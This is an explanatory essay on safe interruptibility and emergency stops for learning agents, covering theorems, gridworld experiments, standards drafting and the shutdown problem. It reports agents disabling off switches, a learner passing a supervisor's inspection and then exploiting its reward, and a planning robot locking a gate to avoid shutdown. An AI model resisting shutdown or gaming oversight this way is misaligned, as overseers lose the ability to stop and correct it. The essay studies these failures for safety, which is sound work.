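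Designers can also plan for the worst case by assuming that the controller will drive the machine towards a person at full speed, and choosing brakes that will stop it in time. If the stop can handle the worst movement the motors can produce, no new behaviour can require more braking than the design allows for.

The same stop also works with any learning program. A manufacturer that replaces Q-learning with a policy-gradient method can rely on the contactor without a new proof about interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems, by contrast, cover particular algorithms under particular conditions, and describe the agent's behavior in the limit.

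There are established ways to keep a stop separate from the controller. Engineers can put the two on different hardware or, if both programs have to run on one computer, use techniques that prevent one program from corrupting the other's memory or using up its processing time. IEC's 2025 draft of the software part has an annex on these techniques.

A segregated stop still provides some protection if the learner makes emergencies more common. In the earlier worked example, a technician tests a single-channel stop once a year. If people need the stop once every ten years, it fails in an emergency about once in 11,400 years. More frequent emergencies raise that rate, but only up to the rate at which the hardware fails, about once in 570 years. This assumes someone repairs the stop after the first failed press.

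Failures by the person pressing the button have no such ceiling. If an operator reacts too late in one emergency out of a hundred, that means about one late reaction in a thousand years when emergencies happen once a decade, but about one every eight years when they happen monthly, even if the hardware never fails. A learner that makes emergencies more common can therefore make the workplace much more dangerous without interfering with the emergency stop.

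The argument for segregation therefore holds only if the learner cannot affect the stop, the people who press it, or how often they need to press it. Engineers can protect the stop by keeping its circuit out of the learner's reach, but separate wiring does not prevent the learner from affecting the people. In the example of Adam's car, the brake worked but he was afraid to use it.

Engineers rely on an estimate for the third condition. According to Lundteigen, a safety requirements specification must state the assumed sources of demand and the demand rate. Designers of a conventional machine can base those assumptions on how its controller behaves in tests. If the controller keeps learning, they also need evidence that its later behaviour will not make the assumptions wrong, and testing the stop cannot provide that evidence.

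## Does the property hold outside the theorem's assumptions?

The 2016 theorem on Q-learning proves that a learner ignores interruptions when learning how to act, but only for a single agent that keeps a table of values for a finite number of states. It does not cover a robot that sees through a camera, which has far too many possible states for a table, or the many machines that share a workplace with other learners.

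The theorem is secure within its assumptions. Most of its proof relies on an older result, that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values. Zhang (2025) proved a version of that result in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Proofs in this field need such scrutiny, and Zhang mentions a peer-reviewed paper on off-policy learning whose correction suggests that a major result was entirely wrong.

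Zhang's theorem assumes a finite number of states, learned values stored in a table, and a fixed rule for choosing actions. Under the 2016 scheme, the agent's rule changes because it explores less over time while θ rises. A machine-checked proof of the 2016 theorem would therefore need steps beyond those in Zhang's proof.

### The off-switch grid

The best-known experiment, in Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), places an agent on a small grid representing a warehouse, where it has to walk to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The shorter route leads through a corridor with an interruption tile. Half the time, the agent has to stay there until the episode ends, which leaves it with −100 points. A longer route takes the agent over a button that disables the interruptions.

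If the direct route takes ten steps, the agent scores 40 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −30. If the detour to disable the off switch adds four steps, the agent scores 36 every time. The agent therefore earns much more reward on average by disabling the switch.

The designers want the agent to take the direct route, so they also keep a second score, the *performance function*, hidden from the agent. It counts reward only from uninterrupted episodes. In the example, the direct route scores 40 and the detour 36. Leike and colleagues call this function an imperfect approximation of the 2016 definition. It can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming, and training an agent on it could introduce a bias.

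"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two agents with small neural networks for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy agent that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press a button that disabled the interruptions. Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the 2016 theorem would suggest. The results leave out the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was often unstable, so they describe training that went fairly well.

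Rainbow's success also depended on recording the move actually made, which Q-learning must do to ignore interruptions. When the agent chose to move left, the interruption replaced that move with one up into a wall, and Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that it learned from the move up.

### Why some learners disable the switch

Langlois and Everitt's model of altered actions, the *modified-action Markov decision process*, helps to explain such differences. It adds one function to the usual description of an environment. The function sets the probability of each action the machine carries out, given the current state and the agent's whole policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the model to make clear that the agent chooses its action without seeing whether someone will change it.

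A learner can avoid such changes in two ways. It can steer towards situations where they are less likely or less restrictive, for instance by disabling an off switch, which Langlois and Everitt call an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also adjust its policy to avoid triggering a change, for instance by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*.

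They compared Q-learning, the ordinary and repaired versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which judges a policy only by the reward it earns.

| Learner | State incentive | Policy incentive | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safe (Virtual) Sarsa | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

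The last column refers to another grid from 2017, in which an agent can drink a flask of whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning estimates the value of drinking as if the agent will still be able to carry out its chosen moves, so the agent drinks, to its own detriment. The same assumption makes the agent leave the off switch alone.

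A designer can get the right behaviour in both grids by treating the two events differently. If the agent records the moves it chose after drinking the whisky, instead of the random moves it made, the whisky's effects count as part of the environment and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This requires the designer to decide in advance which disturbances the agent should ignore.

Langlois and Everitt also built a test of the policy incentive. An agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and its choice takes effect 90% of the time. In either task, it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 2 points in the real task and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 and 1 respectively. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts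 the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

An agent that chose the real task and always worked honestly would average 1.8 points. The four learners did something else:

- Q-learning and Safe Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. The supervisor caught them each time they reached the real task, so they averaged −2.6.
- Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, for an average of 0.6.
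- The evolution strategy worked honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for an average of 2.7.

The evolution strategy scored highest by passing the inspection and then misbehaving. Langlois and Everitt write that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

These experiments used tables but did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. Learning rates that shrink with each visit made training extremely slow on the off-switch grid, so Langlois and Everitt fixed the rate at 0.1. The squares of a constant rate add up to infinity, so random fluctuations need not die out. Individual runs of Safe Sarsa alternated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, which they attribute to the fixed rate.

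### Replacing the table with a neural network

When a program has too many states to store in a table, it uses *function approximation*. It estimates the value of each state from a limited set of adjustable numbers, called weights, often in a neural network. This lets it estimate the value of states it has never seen, but changing a weight to correct one estimate also changes others.

Q-learning can lose the guarantee that its estimates converge when it uses function approximation, because it also uses off-policy learning and *bootstrapping*, which means updating an estimate using other estimates. Sutton and Barto call the combination of these three the *deadly triad*.

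*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. The first leads to the second, which leads back to itself. The discount factor is 0.99, and the reward is always 0, so the correct value of both states is 0.

Suppose the program has a single weight, w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. An update in the first state moves its estimate, w, towards 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w. With a learning rate of 0.1, this multiplies w by 1.098. An update in the second state moves its estimate, 2w, towards 1.98w, which multiplies w by 0.996. Left alone, the machine visits the first state once and then stays in the second, so w shrinks towards 0, the correct value.

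Suppose people interrupt the machine after every ten steps in the second state and carry it back to the first. The program still estimates the value of carrying on uninterrupted, as a safely interruptible learner should. Each round multiplies w by 1.098 once and by 0.996 ten times, so w grows by about 5%. After a hundred rounds, w is more than 200 times its starting value, and it keeps growing.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof relies on interruptions changing which experiences the agent collects without harming its learning. This holds when the agent stores values in a table, because each state has its own entry. With function approximation, the change in experience can determine whether learning works at all. Safe Sarsa has the same weakness, because it also learns the value of uninterrupted behaviour from interrupted experience.

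Training can diverge even without a large network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Baird's 1995 example, in which Q-learning's weights grow without bound in an environment with six states, even though each estimate is a weighted sum. The survey contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that also used approximation and bootstrapping but learned on-policy. However, *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which on-policy training also diverges.

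*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning, the method Rainbow extends, combines all three parts of the triad. Rainbow's good result on the off-switch grid therefore shows that a network can ignore interruptions, but no theorem guarantees that another network will.

Researchers have recovered part of the guarantee. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning that is provably stable when its estimates are weighted sums. The algorithm computes its targets from a separate, slower-changing copy of the estimates and limits how large the estimates can become. The result holds only up to an error caused by the approximation. The 2016 definition requires the agent's loss to shrink to zero, so stability alone would not satisfy it.

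In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues raised the related concern that if interruptions keep pushing an agent into certain states, its network may fit those states too closely at the expense of others. They suggested that the agent could learn more often from stored experiences from long after any interruption, but left this to future work.

### The cart-pole experiments

In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* (2017), Möhn tested learning with approximated values on a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. In one version, an interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than one unit right of centre. Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a form of Sarsa that also passes each correction back to earlier steps. Both estimated values as weighted sums of wave-shaped functions.

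Möhn first reported that interruptions made both learners spend much more time on the left. Armstrong then found a flaw in the counting, which Möhn, posting as rmoehn, explained in a comment. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line, roll back and add more time on the right to its total. Because an interrupted cart could not do this, it would seem biased to the left even if both carts had behaved identically up to the line.

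The revised experiment excluded everything after the first crossing and used ten times as much data. Interruptions moved Sarsa(λ)'s average position from 0.06 units left of centre to 0.12, and Q-learning's from 0.07 to 0.16. Q-learning shifted more than Sarsa(λ), the reverse of what the 2016 results might suggest. But Möhn withdrew the original conclusion and reported having "more questions than answers". The histograms of the cart's position took a long time to settle, and Möhn could not explain their sudden jumps.

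Even a clear shift would not have contradicted the theorem. The interruptions ended the episode instead of replacing the agent's action, so the lost reward was part of the environment. Q-learning with a table would normally learn to avoid that loss too. The experiment changed both how the agent was interrupted and how it stored values, so it cannot show how much either change contributed. Möhn proposed repeating it with the 2016 scheme.

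### Several learners at once

The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best possible policy. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and they may never settle on a stable arrangement. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed a different property, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, with two conditions:

- For some schedule on which θ rises to 1, the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
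- Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action taken, the way an estimate changes does not depend on θ.

Whether agents meet the second condition depends on what they can observe. *Joint action learners* see what every agent does and estimate the value of each combination of actions. They meet the condition if they use a rule such as Q-learning's. *Independent learners* see only their own actions and do not meet it even with the same rule.

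El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the failure with a small game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. People press both agents' buttons at every step. An interruption forces the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1, which the second currently prefers.

When the first agent chooses 0, it earns a reward only if the second does too. The second agent must escape interruption, explore and happen to pick 0, which has a probability of (1 − θ) × ε × ½. If ε is 0.2, the probability is 10% when θ is 0 and 1% when θ is 0.9. The first agent observes only that choosing 0 rarely earns a reward, so the second agent's interruptions affect what it learns, just as Adam's braking affected what Bob's car learned.

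The fix is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the step if so. In the remaining steps, the second agent picks 0 with probability ε × ½, regardless of θ. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then satisfy both conditions, given enough exploration.

Discarding steps can leave little data to learn from. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of interruption at every step, about 90% of the steps remain. If people press all ten buttons constantly and θ is 0.9, only one step in ten billion remains.

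Dynamic safe interruptibility is also a weaker guarantee than the original property, because it protects each update but doesn't cover what the agents eventually learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions make agents update some estimates more often than others, which can push a group towards one stable arrangement when several are possible.

### Policy gradients

In policy-gradient methods such as A2C, the agent acts according to its current policy, and the method makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was better than expected. Q-learning instead looks up the best next action. Suppose the agent on the off-switch grid takes each route half the time. The direct route averages −30 and the detour 36, so the overall average is 3. A policy-gradient method then makes the agent more likely to take the detour and use the button.

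This is on-policy learning, because the calculation averages over what the current policy does. Once the policy changes, the old experiences come from behaviour the agent no longer follows. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, reuses each batch of experience for a few updates but limits how far the policy can move from the policy that produced the batch.

Developers use policy-gradient methods for most of the reinforcement learning that tunes large language models. The model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Q-learning theorem does not cover this training. A2C's behaviour suggests that a policy-gradient learner can come to avoid interruptions, but only if they occur during training and reduce its reward.

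Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ignored this, always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy exploited it and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and had the lowest average, −0.54. It neither ignored the changes to its actions nor adapted well to them, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

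### Recent tests of interruption

Newer experiments on interruption mostly test other properties. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) calls web-browsing agents "interruptible" if they can adapt when a user changes a request midway through a task. The test measures how often they complete the new request within a given number of actions. An agent could score very well and still learn to avoid being stopped.

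Conrad and colleagues interrupted their simulated drones during PPO training. The share of episodes with an interruption rose from zero to one half over the first two million of five million steps. Each interruption began at a random time and lasted between 0.5 and 2 seconds. Since the timing did not depend on where the drone was, flying elsewhere would not have prevented an interruption. The drones therefore had little opportunity to learn avoidance. The researchers measured how well the drones flew afterwards.

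One test by Conrad and colleagues shows that an interruption can harm a policy even when no learning takes place. They copied the internal memory of a drone that had just been interrupted into a matching drone that had flown without interruption. The second drone's position and current observations stayed the same, but its collision rate rose by 4.6%.

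## Could safe interruptibility have been written as a requirement that an assessor can check?

Between 2016 and 2019, a standards committee could have written a checkable rule for learning programs that keep their values in a table. For other learners, including those that use neural networks, there was no accepted test for a committee to cite. Three illustrative draft wordings, none taken from a standard, show the difficulty.

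### What makes a requirement verifiable

ISO and the IEC share drafting rules, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*. The ninth edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines a requirement as a provision that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", and committees may include only verifiable requirements. The rules forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because two assessors could disagree about what is sufficient. Verifiability is not among the edition's listed significant changes since 2018, so a committee working in 2019 faced essentially the same rule.

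A committee may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless it knows a test method that can verify the claim "in a reasonably short time", and a manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for such a method. This part of the rule matters particularly for learning machines.

An assessor can verify a requirement by inspection, analysis or test. To check that resetting an emergency stop does not start the machine, the assessor presses the button, resets it and sees whether the machine starts. A failure rate needs analysis, because a contactor may take 570 years to stick, which is too long to test. Some clauses in ISO 13850 are less clear, and an assessor has to judge what counts as stopping "in an appropriate manner". A rule for machines that learn would not have needed a perfect criterion either, but an assessor would have needed some way to tell that a machine had failed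 it.

The Directives also recommend stating requirements in terms of performance rather than design. In their example of a table, "four wooden legs" is a design requirement and passing a stability test is a performance requirement. Performance requirements leave designers free to find better solutions, though the testing can be slow and expensive. For a learning machine, a design requirement would concern how the program updates its estimates, and a performance requirement would concern what the machine does after people have interrupted it.

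### A rule about the update

> **Illustrative wording 1.** The next action that the learning program uses to compute the target of a value update shall not be one that an interruption forced on the machine.

This wording turns the Safe Sarsa repair into a requirement. The words "as the next action" are essential, because a shorter rule that updates shall not use forced actions at all would also stop the program from learning the value of the forced action itself. If an interruption makes the robot stand still in the rain, for example, Q-learning updates its estimate for standing still, and Orseau and Armstrong's proof allows this. A program could comply with the shorter rule only by discarding every interrupted step, which can bring back the bias that the rule is meant to remove.

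An assessor could check the longer rule by finding the line of code that computes the target and tracing where the next action comes from. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa comply, but ordinary Sarsa breaks the rule whenever an interruption forces the next action.

Two calculations would confirm the finding without any training. The assessor fills the table with the correct values from the two-state example and gives the program one step, from s₁ to s₂ with a reward of 1. In the first calculation, the agent then freely chooses action a. In the second, an interruption forces it to take action b. The program complies if the two targets are equal. For Safe Sarsa, the assessor has to use the same random numbers both times. The check takes less than a second, and any two assessors would get the same result.

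A second rule would need to require the program to record the action the machine actually carried out, because a program that is never notified of a stop can comply with the first rule and still learn to avoid stops. An assessor could check the second rule by pressing the stop button and reading the log.

More seriously, some learners comply with the rule without being safe. An evolution strategy complies automatically because it has no value updates, but Langlois and Everitt's version learned to disable the off switch. A Q-learning program with a neural network also complies, but no theorem guarantees that its estimates converge. The rule also does nothing about interruptions that end an episode instead of forcing an action, as in Möhn's cart-pole experiment.

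A committee could deal with this by limiting the rule to programs that store a separate estimate for every state and action. The standard would have to state that limit prominently, or buyers might think a certificate covered any learning machine.

Wording 1 is also a design rule of the "four wooden legs" kind. The Directives allow such a rule when a committee cannot determine the necessary performance, and suggest adding "or any other material or product proved to be equally suitable". They also make an exception for products such as pressure vessels, where an assessor may have to inspect the manufacturing process as well as the finished product. A committee could make a similar case for learned policies, because faults in the training process can be hard to find in the finished policy.

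### A proof of the property

> **Illustrative wording 2.** The learning program shall be safely interruptible under assumptions that the manufacturer states and shows to hold where the machine is used.

A requirement that names safe interruptibility itself could be met by any program proven to have that property. The manufacturer of a robot that uses Q-learning or Safe Sarsa could cite Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 theorems. An assessor could reject ordinary Sarsa because Orseau and Armstrong proved that it lacks the property.

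No test could show whether a robot meets the definition, however, because the definition concerns behaviour in the limit. A robot that avoids interruption during a test could later stop doing so, and one that has not avoided it could start on the next step. The assessor therefore has to rely entirely on the proof and on evidence that its assumptions hold.

The table applies this to a warehouse robot that uses Q-learning.

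| Assumption | What the assessor can do | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards are bounded | Read the reward function | Met |
| Learning rates shrink at a suitable speed | Read the schedule | Met by 1/n, but not by a fixed rate of 0.1 |
| There are finitely many states, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action | Compare the state the program records with everything that affects the robot | Doubtful, since battery charge, worn tyres and nearby people all matter |
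| The robot can get from any state to any other | Look for damage that nobody can undo | Not met if a fall from the loading dock would destroy the robot |
| The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often | Read the exploration and interruption schedules | The schedules may be correct, but the robot's working life is finite |

The condition on learning rates also conflicts with the reason for letting a robot learn on the job. Orseau and Armstrong want a property for agents that keep adapting to a changing environment, but their theorem on Q-learning assumes the environment's rules stay the same. With a learning rate of 1/n, the thousandth experience of an action moves the action's estimated value only a thousandth of the way to the new target. If the owner rearranges the warehouse in the third year, the robot will hardly adjust. A fixed rate of 0.1 would let it adapt, but the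 theorem would no longer apply.

The calculation for a single-channel emergency stop also relies on an assumption, that the failure rate is constant, but it produces a number that the owner can compare with the failures technicians record. The 2016 theorems give no figure for how often a robot may still avoid interruptions in its tenth year, so no service record could contradict them.

A committee could ask for a proof with a deadline, such as a loss below 0.01 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong proved no such deadline. If the button is pressed constantly and works reliably, one exploratory try could take longer than a robot's working life, so a deadline long enough to cover such cases would be useless in practice.

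### A test of trained agents

> **Illustrative wording 3.** The manufacturer shall train agents in pairs that differ only in whether people interrupt them during training. In tests, the rate at which agents trained with interruptions avoid the stop shall be no more than 1 in 1,000 above the rate for the other agents, at 95% confidence.

This is a performance requirement, so it applies equally to a table, a neural network or an evolution strategy, but it needs a definition of "avoid". On the off-switch grid, avoidance means stepping on the button that disables the interruptions. For the warehouse robot, it could mean sorting boxes when there are boxes outside to carry. A robot would pass if it avoided the stop in a way that was not on the assessor's list.

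#### How many trials

The number of trials is smallest if agents trained without interruptions never avoid the stop, so that any avoidance in the other group counts as a failure. Suppose an interrupted agent avoids the stop with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that chance must be at most 5%:

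(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 10⁻³ the exact answer is 2,995 trials, and for 10⁻⁵ it is about 300,000. Allowing one failure raises the first figure to about 4,700. The assessor has to decide how many failures to allow before the test starts, because otherwise a manufacturer could keep testing until the results passed.

Functional safety already has calculations like this. The 2000 edition of IEC 61508-7, which BSI (2000) published in Britain, has an annex on judging existing software by probability. One of its tables gives the operating history needed for confidence in each safety integrity level. The annex is informative, so it adds no requirements.

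The test becomes much larger if uninterrupted agents sometimes do the same thing for other reasons. Suppose they take the longer route in 5% of trials. The assessor then has to compare two uncertain rates. Even if both groups turn out to have exactly the same rate, the number of trials in each group has to satisfy

1.645 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / n) ≤ 0.001

which takes about 257,000 trials per group. A good test task is therefore one in which an agent has no reason to go near the stop except to avoid being interrupted.

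#### One agent or many

Three thousand trials of a single trained agent provide evidence about that agent only. That is enough if the manufacturer copies one policy into every robot it sells. But training the same program again can produce a different policy, as the unstable runs in *AI Safety Gridworlds* showed, so a claim about the learning method requires a newly trained pair for each trial.

At a million training steps per agent, 3,000 pairs of agents take 6 billion steps. A simulator running 10,000 steps a second would finish in about a week, but a real robot making ten decisions a second would need 19 years. For 300,000 pairs, the simulator would need nearly two years. Manufacturers can run many simulators at once, so training time need not rule out the test, but they would have to do nearly all of the training in simulation.

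#### Why the trials must resemble use

The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a finished robot avoids the stop on 1% of its trips in the rain and never in dry weather. The manufacturer tests it on 3,000 trips in a dry month, and it rains on 30 of them. The chance that the robot gets through all 30 without a failure is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so it will probably pass. In a country where it rains on half of the trips, the robot will avoid the stop on 0.5% of them, which is five times the limit.

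More trials in the same dry month would not solve this. The manufacturer has to know how often each condition occurs in use and choose the trials to match. This is especially hard for emergency stops, because people often press them in situations that nobody foresaw.

#### Why further learning voids the result

The statistics also assume a constant failure probability, which an agent that keeps learning does not have. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on modelling software in safety functions, points out that the probability must stay constant over the product's service life, however many demands there are.

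A test result can quickly become out of date, as a Sarsa agent in the two-state environment shows. If the manufacturer trains the agent without interruptions and switches off learning for the test, it takes a in s₁ in all 3,000 trials and passes. The factory then switches learning back on with a fixed rate of 0.1, and people start interrupting the agent in s₂ with θ at 0.5. After five updates, its estimate for a has on average fallen below its estimate for b, and the agent begins to avoid s₂.

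Continued learning can also make a program worse at handling rare events. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 warns that such learning may overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. Emergency stops are rare by design, so a year of ordinary work gives the program little information about them.

A manufacturer could respond by testing the whole learning process. It would let thousands of copies learn for ten simulated years, interrupt them as often as in real use, and test them at intervals. The result would cover learning within those ten years if the simulated warehouse, weather and people matched the real ones. Without such a programme, wording 3 works best for a policy that developers train with interruptions and then freeze. A test under that wording could detect a robot that had learned in training to stay indoors.

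### Interlocks and the motive to defeat them

Machinery standards already contain requirements about human incentives. An *interlock*, such as the switch on a blade's hinged cover, prevents a machine from running dangerously while a guard is open. Operators sometimes tape the switch down so they can work with the cover open.

ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks, comes from the same ISO committee as the emergency-stop standard. Its 2024 final draft defines *defeat* as a reasonably foreseeable action that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it, by hand or with readily available objects such as screws, coins, adhesive tape and string. The machine then runs in a way its designer did not intend, or without the necessary protection.

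One remedy is to make defeat harder. For example, a switch may respond only to a matching coded part on the guard, and the draft classes the coding as high-level if there are more than 1,000 variations. Another is to give people less reason to try. In a note in an amendment to the first edition, ISO (2007) explained that alternative operating modes "can avoid the temptation and/or motivation of defeat". The 2013 edition went further by requiring designers to minimise the motivation to defeat an interlock, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a summary by the interlock maker Fortress Safety. The contents list from DIN, the German standards body, shows that the newer edition has a clause on the subject.

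"Minimise" is hard to verify, so the standard includes a method for assessing the incentive to defeat a protective device. The research institute of the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) developed the method, and DGUV's web application, *MaSeM*, guides users through it. The user lists the machine's operating modes, its protective devices and every task that people carry out in the protected area. For each task, the user enters what someone would gain by defeating the device, such as faster production or a better view of the work. The application then determines the incentive. An assessor can check that the designer did this for every task and can question individual entries.

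#### The German surveys

The institute's interest came partly from a survey of metalworking firms. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) report that 940 respondents, about two-thirds of them safety experts, estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily defeated. Safety specialists working inside the firms estimated just under a third. Neither figure comes from a count of the devices.

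Saving time was the main motive, with faster work, time pressure and higher output making up 43% of the reasons respondents gave. Apfeld and colleagues also examined 202 cases of defeated devices, and about half of the machines carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. These machines had gone through the normal conformity process, and people still had a reason to defeat their guards.

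DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a later survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, in which 839 people estimated on average that protective devices are defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. The first survey asked about devices in metalworking and the second about machines in many industries, so the fall from 37% does not show that the 2013 standard worked. Respondents most often named troubleshooting, set-up and repair as the tasks for which people defeat guards. DGUV explains that people have an incentive to do so when the manufacturer provides no safe operating mode adequate for the task.

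#### How far the precedent carries

An operator who tapes down a switch and a robot that stays indoors are both responding to a safety measure that interrupts their work. The interlock standard therefore shows that a committee can treat this kind of response as a foreseeable hazard and require designers to assess it before anyone is hurt.

In some ways a robot's incentives would be easier to assess than a person's. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites a review that found 72 possible incentives for people to bypass safeguards, including ones related to ergonomics, behaviour and the corporate climate. A reinforcement learner has one incentive, the reward its designers wrote. They could list the warehouse robot's tasks and compare the average reward for each with and without interruptions. A committee could have required that calculation,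 and an assessor could have repeated it. For a task with very many states, though, working out the best way to avoid a stop may be as hard as training the robot.

The designers could then remove the incentive, for instance by putting a roof over the yard so nobody has to stop the robot in the rain. This is equivalent to giving a machine a safe mode for set-up.

Under safe interruptibility, the learner would still earn more reward by avoiding interruptions, but it does not respond to that incentive. A machinery committee cannot specify an operator who does not care about finishing early. The interlock standard is therefore a precedent for requiring designers to look for incentives, but it offers no method for checking that a learner ignores them.

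The standard also relies on experience with people. Engineers have learned from decades of accidents that operators use tape, coins and spare keys to bypass guards, so "reasonably foreseeable" has a fairly clear meaning. Nobody had a comparable record for learning machines in 2016. Employers can also train and supervise operators, and explain why a guard matters.

Even with that experience, the requirement's effect is uncertain. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes bypassing as a common problem despite the standard. Five safety practitioners in the study applied a related assessment to 18 machines in four Quebec plants. They found it usable, giving it an overall satisfaction score of 82%, but the study did not measure whether people bypassed fewer guards afterwards.

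### What a committee could have written by 2019

The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 could not have included safe interruptibility because it came out before Orseau and Armstrong's paper. By the end of 2017, a committee could have written wording 1, because Orseau and Armstrong had published their proofs and El Mhamdi and colleagues had expressed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa as a condition on the update. The committee could have combined that condition with a requirement to record the actions the machine carried out, and limited both to learners that use tables.

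A rule that narrow would not have belonged in ISO 13850, which applies to machinery in general. It would have fit better in a standard for one class of machine, or in a technical specification, which the Directives allow for subjects "still under technical development". The committee might reasonably have decided that the work was not worthwhile, because under the Directives committees are to take market conditions into account, and a machine that stores what it learns in a table and works near people would have been an unusual product.

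The committee could also have borrowed the incentive assessment from ISO 14119, which was already in use. It could have required designers to calculate whether a learner would gain by avoiding its stop. This requirement would have covered more machines than wording 1, and an assessor could have checked the calculation wherever the task was small enough to solve.

Wording 3 was less ready. *AI Safety Gridworlds* provided a small test environment in 2017, but no standard defined avoidance, set an acceptable rate for it or explained how to match the trials to a real workplace. A committee could have recommended such a test with the word "should", which would have encouraged manufacturers to try it and publish their results. But under its own drafting rules, the committee could not have made safe interruptibility a requirement for neural networks without an accepted test method.

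## Where does the comparison with a physical stop fail for agents that plan?

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions it has experienced. An agent that plans can foresee that someone may stop it even if no one ever has, so it can have a reason to prevent a stop even if its learning rule did not give it one. The comparison with a physical stop also fails if the agent can alter the mechanism that stops it, if halting it leaves harm behind, or if it is running in places the stop does not cover. Machinery engineers face versions of the last two problems in ordinary factories, but they can usually resolve them before a machine goes into service.

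### A motive without any interruptions

Suppose the warehouse robot uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of its actions. According to the model, people shut the robot down when it rains, and they cannot reach the yard if the gate is locked. With a discount factor of 0.9, sorting boxes forever is worth 6. Carrying boxes with the gate open is worth about 5, because shutdowns remove half the reward. Locking the gate, which takes one unrewarded step, and then carrying boxes in any weather is worth 9. The robot will therefore lock the gate on its first dry morning, before anyone has shut it down.

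The robot's motive to avoid being stopped comes from its model, not from its experience, so a better update rule would not help. Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent leaves its interruptions out of its plans, but a robot that predicts what the people around it will do takes interruptions into account. Yudkowsky said the 2016 paper did not cover this case.

#### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, studied this kind of agent a year before the paper on safe interruptibility. It calls an AI system *corrigible* if the system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them,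 and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

Corrigibility is a much broader property than safe interruptibility. An agent can be safely interruptible even if the wire to its stop button has been cut, but a corrigible agent would also report the fault.

Soares and colleagues examined a smaller version, the *shutdown problem*, for an agent that maximises a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. They wanted a function with five properties:

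1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

If an agent gets one score for its normal work and another for shutting down when asked, it has a reason to interfere with the stop button unless the two scores are equal. Suppose the work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 4, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The agent expects 7 points if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it gives up 1 point to make sure nobody presses it, so it prevents the press. If shutting down is worth 20 points instead, the agent expects 15 by leaving the button alone and 19 by giving up 1 point to provoke a press.

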